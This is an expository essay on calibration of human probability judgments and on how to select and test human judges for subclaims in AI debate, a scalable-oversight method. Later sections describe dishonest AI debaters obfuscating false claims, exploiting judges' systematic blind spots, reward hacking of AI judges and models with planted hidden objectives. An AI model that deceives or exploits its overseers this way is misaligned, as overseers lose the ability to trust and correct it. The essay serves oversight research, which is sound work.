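In 2002, Derek Koehler, Lyle Brenner and Dale Griffin traced miscalibration to the way people use evidence. On their theory, people judge how strongly the evidence about a particular case points to an outcome, and largely neglect two facts about the whole class of cases, which are the base rate and how predictable the outcomes are. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, set out the errors this should produce:

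| Type of case | Expected error |
| --- | --- |
| The event is rare | Probabilities too high |
| The event is common | Probabilities too low |
| Outcomes are hard to predict | Probabilities too extreme |
| Outcomes are easy to predict | Probabilities not extreme enough |

The theory has a simple mathematical form. If C is the strength of the evidence about one case and p is the stated probability, then

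ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βC

To stay calibrated, a judge has to raise α when the base rate is higher and raise β when the evidence predicts outcomes better. A judge who neglects the class of cases uses the same α and β for every class. Suppose some evidence justifies a probability of 50% where the base rate is 30%. Where the base rate is 70%, equally strong evidence justifies about 84%, because the prior odds are more than five times higher. Someone who says 50% in both classes is calibrated in the first and about 34 points too low in the second.

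Unlike most of the others, this theory predicts the direction of the error. Doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia and streptococcal infection, both of which were rare among the patients they judged. The finance chiefs faced an unpredictable market and were overconfident. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, and the events they forecast were apparently quite predictable. The theory also predicts the hard-easy effect.

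The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts, although the theory predicts the opposite. The St. Louis forecasters' average forecast was almost exactly right, although the theory predicts that they would overestimate the chance of rain because it fell in less than a quarter of the periods. They had evidently learned to allow for the base rate, and the theory does not explain how.

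#### Experts who judge inventions

Åstebro and Koehler tested Shanteau's theory on analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre, who evaluate new product ideas for inventors. An analyst spends five to seven hours on an idea, rates it on 37 points such as profitability and development risk, and compares it with similar ideas from the past. Colleagues then criticise the assessment at a meeting and agree on a grade from A to E. Most of these conditions would be favourable under the theory, but the feedback would not, because the centre learned how old ideas had fared mainly from newspaper articles that staff came across.

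The researchers learned the outcomes of 559 ideas by telephone, and 60 (11%) had reached the market. The analysts had ranked the ideas well. 71% of the ideas graded A reached the market, compared with 24% of those graded B, 20% for C, 4% for D and 1% for E. A statistical formula fitted to the same outcomes was only slightly more accurate. But the probabilities implied by the grades were too high and too extreme, as the theory predicts for events that are rare and hard to foresee.

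The evidence on discrimination is stronger than the evidence on calibration, because the analysts never stated probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler estimated them from how likely each idea was to receive an A, B or C. Recommending an idea with a one in four chance of success could be reasonable, but it would look like overconfidence on this measure. The senior analyst had also told the researchers that fewer than 10% of ideas were likely to succeed commercially, so the centre knew that the base rate was low.

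#### Knowing a base rate and using it

Clinicians, too, seem to know how common a disease is while overestimating its probability in individual patients. *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments* (Brenner, Griffin and Koehler, 2012) reports an experiment that reproduced this gap. In it, 57 business students saw the sales and costs of 100 fictional companies, one at a time. They stated the probability that each company's share price would rise, immediately learned whether it had, and could earn money for accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a market in which either 30% or 70% of prices rose.

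| | 30% market | 70% market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students' later estimate of how many prices had risen | 34% | 76% |
| Average probability they had given to individual companies | 37.5% | 56.5% |

The students had learned the base rates quite well, but their judgments of individual companies reflected only about half the difference between the markets. The researchers also varied how well sales and costs predicted the share price, but the students did not detectably adjust for that.

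A second experiment provided more practice, again with immediate feedback. In it, 108 students set prices on certificates for 260 companies, each paying $10 if the company's share price rose. The students made less than half of the adjustment that the base rate called for, and they did not improve from one block of 80 companies to the next.

Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause than any comparison between professions. It shows that complete, immediate feedback on very similar cases can leave people miscalibrated. However, the students saw far fewer cases than a forecaster sees in a career, and nobody showed them their calibration curves.

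Some domains may encourage people more than others do to think about base rates. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* contrasts someone waiting for a bingo number with a juror who is unsure whether a defendant is guilty. The bingo player may imagine the results of many similar draws, while the juror's uncertainty is about the strength of their own beliefs. Cards and rain are more like bingo, which might help bridge players and weather forecasters to be well calibrated, but none of the studies of these groups tested this.

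### How much feedback it takes

Even an attentive learner needs a lot of feedback to notice a moderate error. Suppose someone's 90% claims are true only 80% of the time. The record will fluctuate by chance, and a common rule is to take a gap seriously once it is twice its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance fluctuation. If a is the true frequency and g is the gap, the number of resolved claims needed is

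n = a(1 − a) × (2 / g)²

If a learner gives 90% confidence to claims that are true 80% of the time, the gap reaches two standard errors after 0.8 × 0.2 × (2 / 0.1)² = 64 claims. If 85% of the claims are true, the gap is half as large and the number rises to about 204. These are minimum figures, because chance would still hide the gap about half the time. To notice it four times out of five, the learner would need roughly twice as many claims.

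These totals include only claims given a probability of about 90%. The table assumes that a bridge player judges 25 contracts a session, plays three sessions a week and is about 90% sure of a fifth of the contracts. It also assumes that a weather forecaster makes 300 forecasts a year and gives a probability of about 90% in a tenth of them.

| | 64 claims | 204 claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge player | About 4 weeks | About 14 weeks |
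| Weather forecaster | About 2 years | About 7 years |
| Someone who makes one such forecast a year | 64 years | 204 years |

Someone who forecasts once a year will therefore never have enough cases to detect an error of this size. The calculation assumes the cases are independent, so people whose cases tend to succeed or fail together need even more cases.

The finance chiefs can't blame a shortage of feedback, though, because their error was so large. Their 80% ranges contained the return only 36% of the time, a gap of 44 points. By the same formula, about five forecasts are enough to detect a gap that large, so executives who kept a record could have seen the problem within a few years.

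The Canadian analysts were well calibrated, although each made only about a hundred of the scored forecasts over almost seven years, spread across several probabilities. None of them could have corrected a 10-point error at a single probability from that record alone, so their calibration probably came from something else.

People need fewer cases to learn only whether they are overconfident in general, because they can pool all their answers. Someone who gets two-thirds of the answers right can detect average overconfidence of about 7 percentage points from a session of 200 questions. This may be why Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants improved so much after one session.

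### Noise and misleading questions

Some overconfidence may be an artefact of how researchers measure it. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's answers can make them look overconfident even if their underlying judgments are sound.

Imagine someone whose private judgment is that each of 300 claims is 70% likely, and 210 of the claims are in fact true. The person is careless with numbers and writes 50%, 70% or 90% at random:

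| Stated probability | Claims | True |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 70% |
| 70% | 100 | 70% |
| 90% | 100 | 70% |

Random error can make a person seem overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 50%, even when their private judgment is right throughout. According to Wright and colleagues, a large body of research shows that such error can explain much but not all of the observed miscalibration.

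In this example, the average stated probability is still 70%, which matches the share of true claims. This kind of noise therefore can't explain errors that mostly go in one direction, such as the doctors' overestimates for patients with sore throats.

The difference between noise and bias matters mainly when choosing a remedy, because averaging several answers to the same question reduces noise but not any bias they share.

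The choice of questions can also make people look overconfident. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin argued that people learn from everyday life how reliable various clues are, and that researchers choose questions on which those clues fail unusually often. Suppose the city with the better-known football team is the larger one in 80% of all pairs of cities. Someone who relies on this clue and says they are 80% sure is calibrated across all pairs. If a researcher prefers surprising pairs and the clue works for only half of them, the same person will look overconfident by 30 percentage points.

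This is a serious objection to studies that use general-knowledge quizzes, and it could apply to the survey of security officials. It matters less for the comparison between the officials and the public, because both groups responded to the same statements.

The objection is weak where nobody picked the questions. Patients come to a clinic with whatever illness they have, bridge deals are random, and the stock market's return is the same for every finance chief. Brenner and colleagues' experiment also avoids the problem. A computer generated the companies at random, and the students learned from the same market they were tested on, so their failure to use the base rate was a real error.

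### An experiment that could isolate a cause

The nine groups in the first table are too few to show which feature produces calibration, because seven features that are either present or absent can combine in 128 ways. The features also tend to occur together. Weather forecasters have fast, clear and complete feedback, similar cases and practice with numbers, so their record would look the same whichever of these was responsible. The groups differ in talent, amount of practice and who chose the questions as well.

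An experiment could separate the causes by assigning beginners to different kinds of feedback at random. Brenner and colleagues' simulated market would be a good starting point, because the researcher knows the right probability for every case and can keep the base rate and the predictability the same for everyone. All participants would judge the same several hundred companies, for the same pay, in one of five groups:

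| Group | Outcomes shown | When | Calibration curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full feedback | All | Immediately | No |
| Delayed feedback | All | A week later | No |
| Selective feedback | Only companies the participant rated above 50% | Immediately | No |
| Random feedback | As many as in the selective group, chosen at random | Immediately | No |
| Full feedback with curve | All | Immediately | After every 100 companies |

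The random group is necessary because the selective group also receives less feedback than the full group. If the selective group did worse than the full group, the cause might be either the smaller amount of feedback or the way it was selected. Comparing the selective group with the random group would show which.

Afterwards, everyone would judge new companies without feedback and then answer easy and hard questions on an unrelated subject. The researchers would have to report calibration, the direction of the error, and discrimination separately, since a group might merely have become more cautious. They should also ask for some judgments twice to measure how much of the error is noise.

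If people's average overconfidence has a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 people per group would detect differences of about 4 points with reasonable reliability. The experiment would still provide little evidence about the effects of years of professional practice. To study those effects, researchers could randomly choose some trainee doctors to receive a follow-up report on every patient they send home, then compare their probability judgments a year later with those of trainees who hear only about the patients who come back.

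## Choosing judges for new subclaims in AI debate

Someone who judges subclaims in an AI debate may never learn whether those subclaims were true. The people running the debate therefore have to choose judges without the record of outcomes that makes a weather forecaster's probabilities trustworthy. The qualities they should look for depend on the judge's task, and in some versions of debate the judge never states a probability.

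### How a debate narrows to one question

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In the recursive version, the debaters keep breaking a claim into smaller ones until they reach one that a person can judge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge only has to check the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program.

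*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the amount of a debate the judge must inspect need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. Making a problem a thousand times larger therefore adds a fixed amount to the judge's work instead of multiplying it by a thousand. But when a whole debate depends on a few human answers, each mistake can do more damage.

In the basic theory, the human judge is an "oracle" that correctly answers any yes-or-no question simple enough to reach it. Most theoretical work concerns the debaters. One problem is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many subclaims so that nobody can find the false one. For example, a debater might claim that a very large number is prime, and split this into claims that the number has no factor in one range, none in the next, and so on. If the number isn't prime, a quick test can show that some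 subclaim is false, but finding which one could take more computing power than either debater has.

Prover-estimator debate is a way around this problem. One AI, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high, and they break that subclaim down in turn. At the last step a human answers yes or no, and the prover receives

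Reward = d × (h − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, h is 1 if the human answers yes and 0 if no, and d is 1 if the prover called p too low and −1 if the prover called it too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator says 0.7 and the prover calls this too low, the prover gains 0.3 if the human answers yes and loses 0.7 if no.

The debate therefore treats the human's answer as the truth. Suppose 70% of a certain type of subclaim are true, but judges answer yes to 85% of them. An estimator that correctly says 0.7 will lose 0.15 on average whenever the prover calls this too low, and can avoid the loss by saying 0.85. Training would push the estimator towards predicting the judges' mistakes. In this form of debate, organisers should worry more about whether judges' answers are right and their mistakes lean in one direction than about whether judges can state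 good probabilities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a human judge who sometimes makes mistakes. An honest prover can still win if there is enough independent evidence for each answer, because a majority of the judge's rulings on the pieces of evidence will usually be right. With fifteen independent pieces, each of which leads the judge to the right answer two-thirds of the time, the majority is right about 91% of the time. If all fifteen share one flaw and mislead the judge together, the majority is right only 67% of the time. The debate does not check that the evidence is independent, so a person has to judge that too. Bowkis and colleagues think this is a serious gap, because research by copies of one AI system tends to share assumptions, methods and mistakes.

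*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly models human error in a related method, where a person checks the claims of a single AI. The method's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Anyone who uses the method needs measurements of both rates.

### Where the judge's probabilities matter

In other versions of debate, the judge's stated probability determines the debaters' rewards. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge gives the winner's answer 90%, the winner scores −0.15 and the loser −3.32, a gap of 3.17. If the arguments justified only 75%, the gap should have been 1.58. The judge's overconfidence would double the winner's advantage,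 and training would reinforce the winner's behavior more strongly even when the winner had argued for the wrong answer.

Probabilities could also determine how much weight each judge gets. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, asks whether training would improve if it gave confident judgments more weight and poorly calibrated judges less. These two ideas can conflict, because giving more weight to confident judgments rewards overconfidence unless the judges' calibration is checked first.

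Calibration errors matter most when a conclusion depends on many subclaims. Suppose a conclusion requires ten independent subclaims, and a judge considers each one 95% likely. These estimates imply that the conclusion has a 0.95¹⁰ chance of being true, or about 60%. If only 85% of such subclaims are true, the real chance is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. An error of 10 percentage points on each subclaim therefore produces an error of about 40 points on the conclusion.

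Good calibration on each subclaim would not be enough if the subclaims were related. If a conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, and each is 95% likely, the conclusion is 95% likely when the subclaims are all true or false together, but only 50% likely when no two are ever false at once.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude arguments as fragile as this from their guarantee that an honest prover can win. Their main theorem limits how much the conclusion's probability can change when the subclaims' probabilities change. For example, if each subclaim's probability changes by up to 10 points, the conclusion's must change by less than 5. An estimator could defeat a correct ten-step argument by slightly doubting every step. Excluding such arguments makes the method less useful but errs on the side of safety, since a dishonest prover gains nothing from a fragile argument.

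### Debaters choose the questions

In the 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI models the human as a probability distribution over answers instead of a perfect oracle. Repeating a question cannot remove a mistake that people make consistently, so Irving considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones.

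Under this assumption, Irving suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overturn the human's answers to up to that fraction of all questions. A claim that survives doesn't depend on a small set of mistaken answers. One reader objected that all the questions relevant to a narrow topic might fit within the fraction. If the fraction were 2% and questions about one program made up 1% of the total, the attacker could overturn every answer about that program, so true claims about it might fail as well.

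A more basic difficulty is that the fraction depends on who chooses the questions. Suppose a judge is always wrong about one kind of question, such as whether two experiments share a hidden flaw, and right about everything else. If such questions make up 2% of those people ordinarily ask, the judge will score 98% on an ordinary test. But if debaters choose such questions 30% of the time, the same judge will be wrong 30% of the time. These percentages are invented to illustrate Irving's point that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee a low one on the questions trained debaters choose.

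This is a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense, and someone may also profit from the mismatch. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an environment can arise even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Training an AI on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

A debater's opponent has a reason to expose such mistakes, and some experiments suggest that this helps. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single AI argued more persuasively without an opponent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers report that debate training made AI systems less likely to win an AI judge's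 approval without solving the maths problem. However, Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training improved accuracy on maths but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

The judges in these experiments were all AI systems. The results are encouraging for debate as a method, but they can't show how well a human judge would resist debaters trained to persuade people.

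### Early experiments with human judges

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, mostly student debaters, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue.

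The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. They also ran both formats with the AI model GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. The calibration gap in the table is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, without the squaring used in the calibration index.

| | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average calibration gap |
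| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 11 points |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 17 points |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 16 points |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 17 points |

Judges were more accurate and better calibrated when two people debated. When GPT-4 debated instead, debate had no clear advantage, partly because the model was poor at quoting useful evidence and at arguing for wrong answers. In human debates, judges tended to be underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. If ten independent subclaims each had an 88% chance of being true, all ten would be true about 28% of the time.

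The judges learned the right answer after every debate, which the researchers acknowledge may not be possible in real use. The judges also differed in accuracy. The two best judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time, and the top half of the group were right at least 90% of the time. Some of this must be luck, because the researchers identified the best judges after seeing their results, but it suggests that choosing judges carefully could help. Some common mistakes also seem correctable. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% they had stopped after a single round.

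Khan and colleagues used similar stories, with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, as the debater. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with other judges and gave good explanations. They did not select on accuracy, because they wanted a method that would work without known answers. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

These judges were underconfident in debates, even though they received no feedback after their initial training. When the researchers discarded judgments below 75% confidence, 65% remained and accuracy rose to 94%. People can therefore do well after training without continuing feedback, but the answer scale probably helped. It stopped at 95%, so nobody could claim the near certainty that caused problems elsewhere.

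In both experiments, the judges read whole debates and chose between two answers, so neither experiment tested the judging of narrow subclaims. The judges could also rely on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

### Prior beliefs and confirmation bias

Later experiments tested judges who already had an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate also brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, whereas consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

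In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a judge knows an AI's answer and tries to check it. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants stated a probability, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about twenty minutes and gave a final probability. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

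The model was right 75% of the time, so always agreeing with it would have scored 75%. After some sixteen hours of research each, the participants averaged 73% with the AI's suggestions and 74% without them. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, which is weak evidence when someone doesn't know where to look for a contradiction. Specialists thought that only 39% of the AI's suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

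Experience in medicine, law or invented languages had no significant effect, but this was a poor test of expertise because the researchers estimated a single effect of medical experience across all the questions, most of which were unrelated to medicine. The main experiment also involved no debate. In a smaller preliminary experiment, people who saw a single round of AI arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the AI and 75% for the AI alone.

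In the newest human experiment, by Carro and colleagues, 507 participants each chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as nuclear fusion or mirror-image molecules. Those in the main debate group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. The rise was statistically significant, but the percentages imply a group of 92 people, who could plausibly have scored 57.6% by guessing.

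Participants' confidence after a debate somewhat predicted whether they were right. Across the individual and group discussion formats, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy by only one more percentage point. As in the forecasting tournament, judgments made with the highest levels of confidence were little more accurate than those made at the levels just below.

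Carro and colleagues also combined the judgments of small groups. After debates, a simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Weighting had improved accuracy by about the same 3 percentage points before the debates, so the debates did not make it more useful. Discussion between the judges did not improve the group judgments.

None of these experiments reproduces a situation where organisers would need to trust a subclaim judge. UK AISI lists testing prover-estimator debate with human participants as an open problem. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has documented using debate or similar methods in its working systems.

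### Experts, forecasters or trained judges

Organisers could recruit subject experts, forecasters with a scored record, or people trained on subclaims with known answers. The experiments above didn't compare these groups, so any ranking is an inference from how similar people have done at other tasks.

Subject experts should be best at telling true subclaims from false ones in their own field, but the evidence gives little reason to expect them to be well calibrated. The art history lecture improved students' discrimination without reducing their overconfidence on hard slides, and experienced doctors overestimated how many sore throats were streptococcal. Experts may also have favourite theories, and Tetlock's experts did worse when they held strong ones.

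The case for experts is that organisers can correct a judge's numbers but cannot supply missing knowledge. Imagine 100 subclaims, half of them true, and two judges who each lean towards true on 50 and false on the rest:

| | Overconfident expert | Calibrated generalist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated probabilities | 95% and 5% | 60% and 40% |
| Share that are true | 85% and 15% | 60% and 40% |
| Brier score | 0.1375 | 0.24 |
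| Brier score after correction | 0.1275 | 0.24 |

The expert has the better (lower) score even before the expert's probabilities are corrected, and the generalist's need no correction. But the expert's uncorrected probabilities would produce the same error as in the ten-subclaim example, so the case for experts depends on having a reliable correction.

Forecasters with a good record have shown calibration across many subjects, so they are the natural choice if stated probabilities matter most. They will probably be slower to claim certainty and more likely to ask how often similar claims are true. But when the Good Judgment Project's volunteers gave events a 95% chance, those events happened 90% of the time. Ten independent subclaims with that record would all be true about 35% of the time. That is better than the 28% for the judges in the human debates, but far below the 60% expected if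 each subclaim really had a 95% chance of being true.

The forecasters' record may also depend on features many subclaims lack, such as deadlines and known frequencies of similar events. No adversary chose the tournament's questions to exploit the forecasters' weaknesses. A forecaster who has never trained an AI system may have no useful view on whether an experiment would reveal a hidden objective, and an honest answer of 50% would leave the debate undecided.

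People who have trained on subclaims with known answers would at least have practised the right task. A single session of calibration feedback can reduce overconfidence. Khan and colleagues' judges did well after several weeks of practice, but the experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the practice contributed. If the same debaters keep making similar arguments about similar subjects, the subclaims might also be related items in Keren's sense, so that learning one answer helps judges assess the next.

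Training may simply make judges more cautious, which would hurt their performance on easy subclaims. Judges may also learn the habits of particular debaters. Michael and colleagues explain that their judges decided partly based on how they expected debaters to behave, for example by treating an obvious lie as a sign of the wrong answer. A new generation of AI debaters could make such expectations useless or exploit them to mislead the judge.

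On balance, experts seem to be the best default judges for technical subclaims, provided they take calibration training and organisers correct their probabilities. Forecasters may be better when the answer depends mainly on how often something happens. Neither preference is strong enough to justify choosing judges by credentials when organisers could test them instead.

### A test for selecting judges

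Organisers could mix subclaims with checkable answers into ordinary debates, without telling the judges which ones are checkable. In a debate about a computer program, one subclaim might be that deleting a line of code will make a certain test fail. The judge would give a probability before anyone ran the test. For questions about hidden objectives, researchers could train a model to have one, so they would know the answer before the debate began.

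The subclaims should come from trained debaters, because judges will face the questions those debaters ask. Irving points out that organisers can learn what these questions are by observing the debaters. Experts, forecasters and trained judges would all answer the same subclaims after reading the same arguments.

Organisers would then calculate each judge's Brier score and assess calibration and discrimination separately. They would need a second set of subclaims to confirm the result, because the best score on any test is partly luck. If twenty equally good judges each had an 80% chance of being right on each of 50 subclaims, the best of them would typically get about 90% right.

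To correct a judge's probabilities, organisers can fit a curve to the record. A common choice is

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + β ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the stated probability and q is the corrected one. Changing α raises or lowers all the probabilities, and a β below 1 makes them less extreme. Suppose 85% of a judge's 95% claims are true and half of the 50% claims are. Then α is 0 and β is about 0.59, which turns 90% into 78% and 80% into 69%. By the formula in the previous section, a 10-point error at 95% takes at least about 51 resolved claims at that level to detect, so organisers may have to pool judges with similar records.

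Correction works poorly if debaters can predict which subclaims are seeds. They could argue honestly about those and use misleading arguments only on the rest. The organisers would also need to repeat the test whenever they retrained the debaters, since the new debaters may find new weaknesses.

For judges who answer only yes or no, the organisers would instead measure how often each one accepts true and false subclaims. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true ones and 20% of false ones. If half the subclaims in the test are true, 82% of those the judge accepts will be true. If only 10% of the debaters' later subclaims are true, that figure falls to 33%, even though the judge still accepts true and false subclaims at the same rates. This change in the base rate would make a correction based on the test badly wrong.

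### Subclaims that nobody can check

The test's main weakness is that checkable subclaims may differ from the others in ways that affect how well judges assess them. Someone can run a program to see whether a software test fails, but no simple procedure can establish how much an experiment reveals about a future AI system. A judge could be excellent on the first kind of subclaim and poor on the second, and the test would measure only the first. Using models with planted objectives partly addresses this problem, but an objective that arises by itself may produce different evidence.

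Organisers could look for signs of this problem by sorting the seeds by how much work they take to check. If judges' calibration worsens steadily from claims that take a minute to check to claims that take a week, it would be unwise to assume that their correction still holds for claims that nobody can check. If calibration stays level, the correction is more trustworthy, though calibration could still worsen on claims that are harder to check than any of the seeds.

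When a reader asked how anyone could verify the error rate in Irving's model without true answers, someone suggested putting more resources into some of the questions. A team of specialists with several weeks could produce better answers than one judge with an hour, and organisers could score the judge against the team's answers. This would catch mistakes due to haste or ignorance, but it would miss any that the specialists share, which are the mistakes that debaters trained on human approval are most likely to leave uncorrected.

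Even without an answer key, organisers can use disagreement between judges to calculate a minimum error rate. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no answers to 20% of subclaims, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Organisers could also ask some judges about a subclaim and others about its opposite, as Friedman did with the security officials, to see whether people tend to accept whatever they read. Both checks can expose unreliable judges, but agreement does not show that the judges are right, because two judges with the same blind spot would agree every time a debater exploited it.
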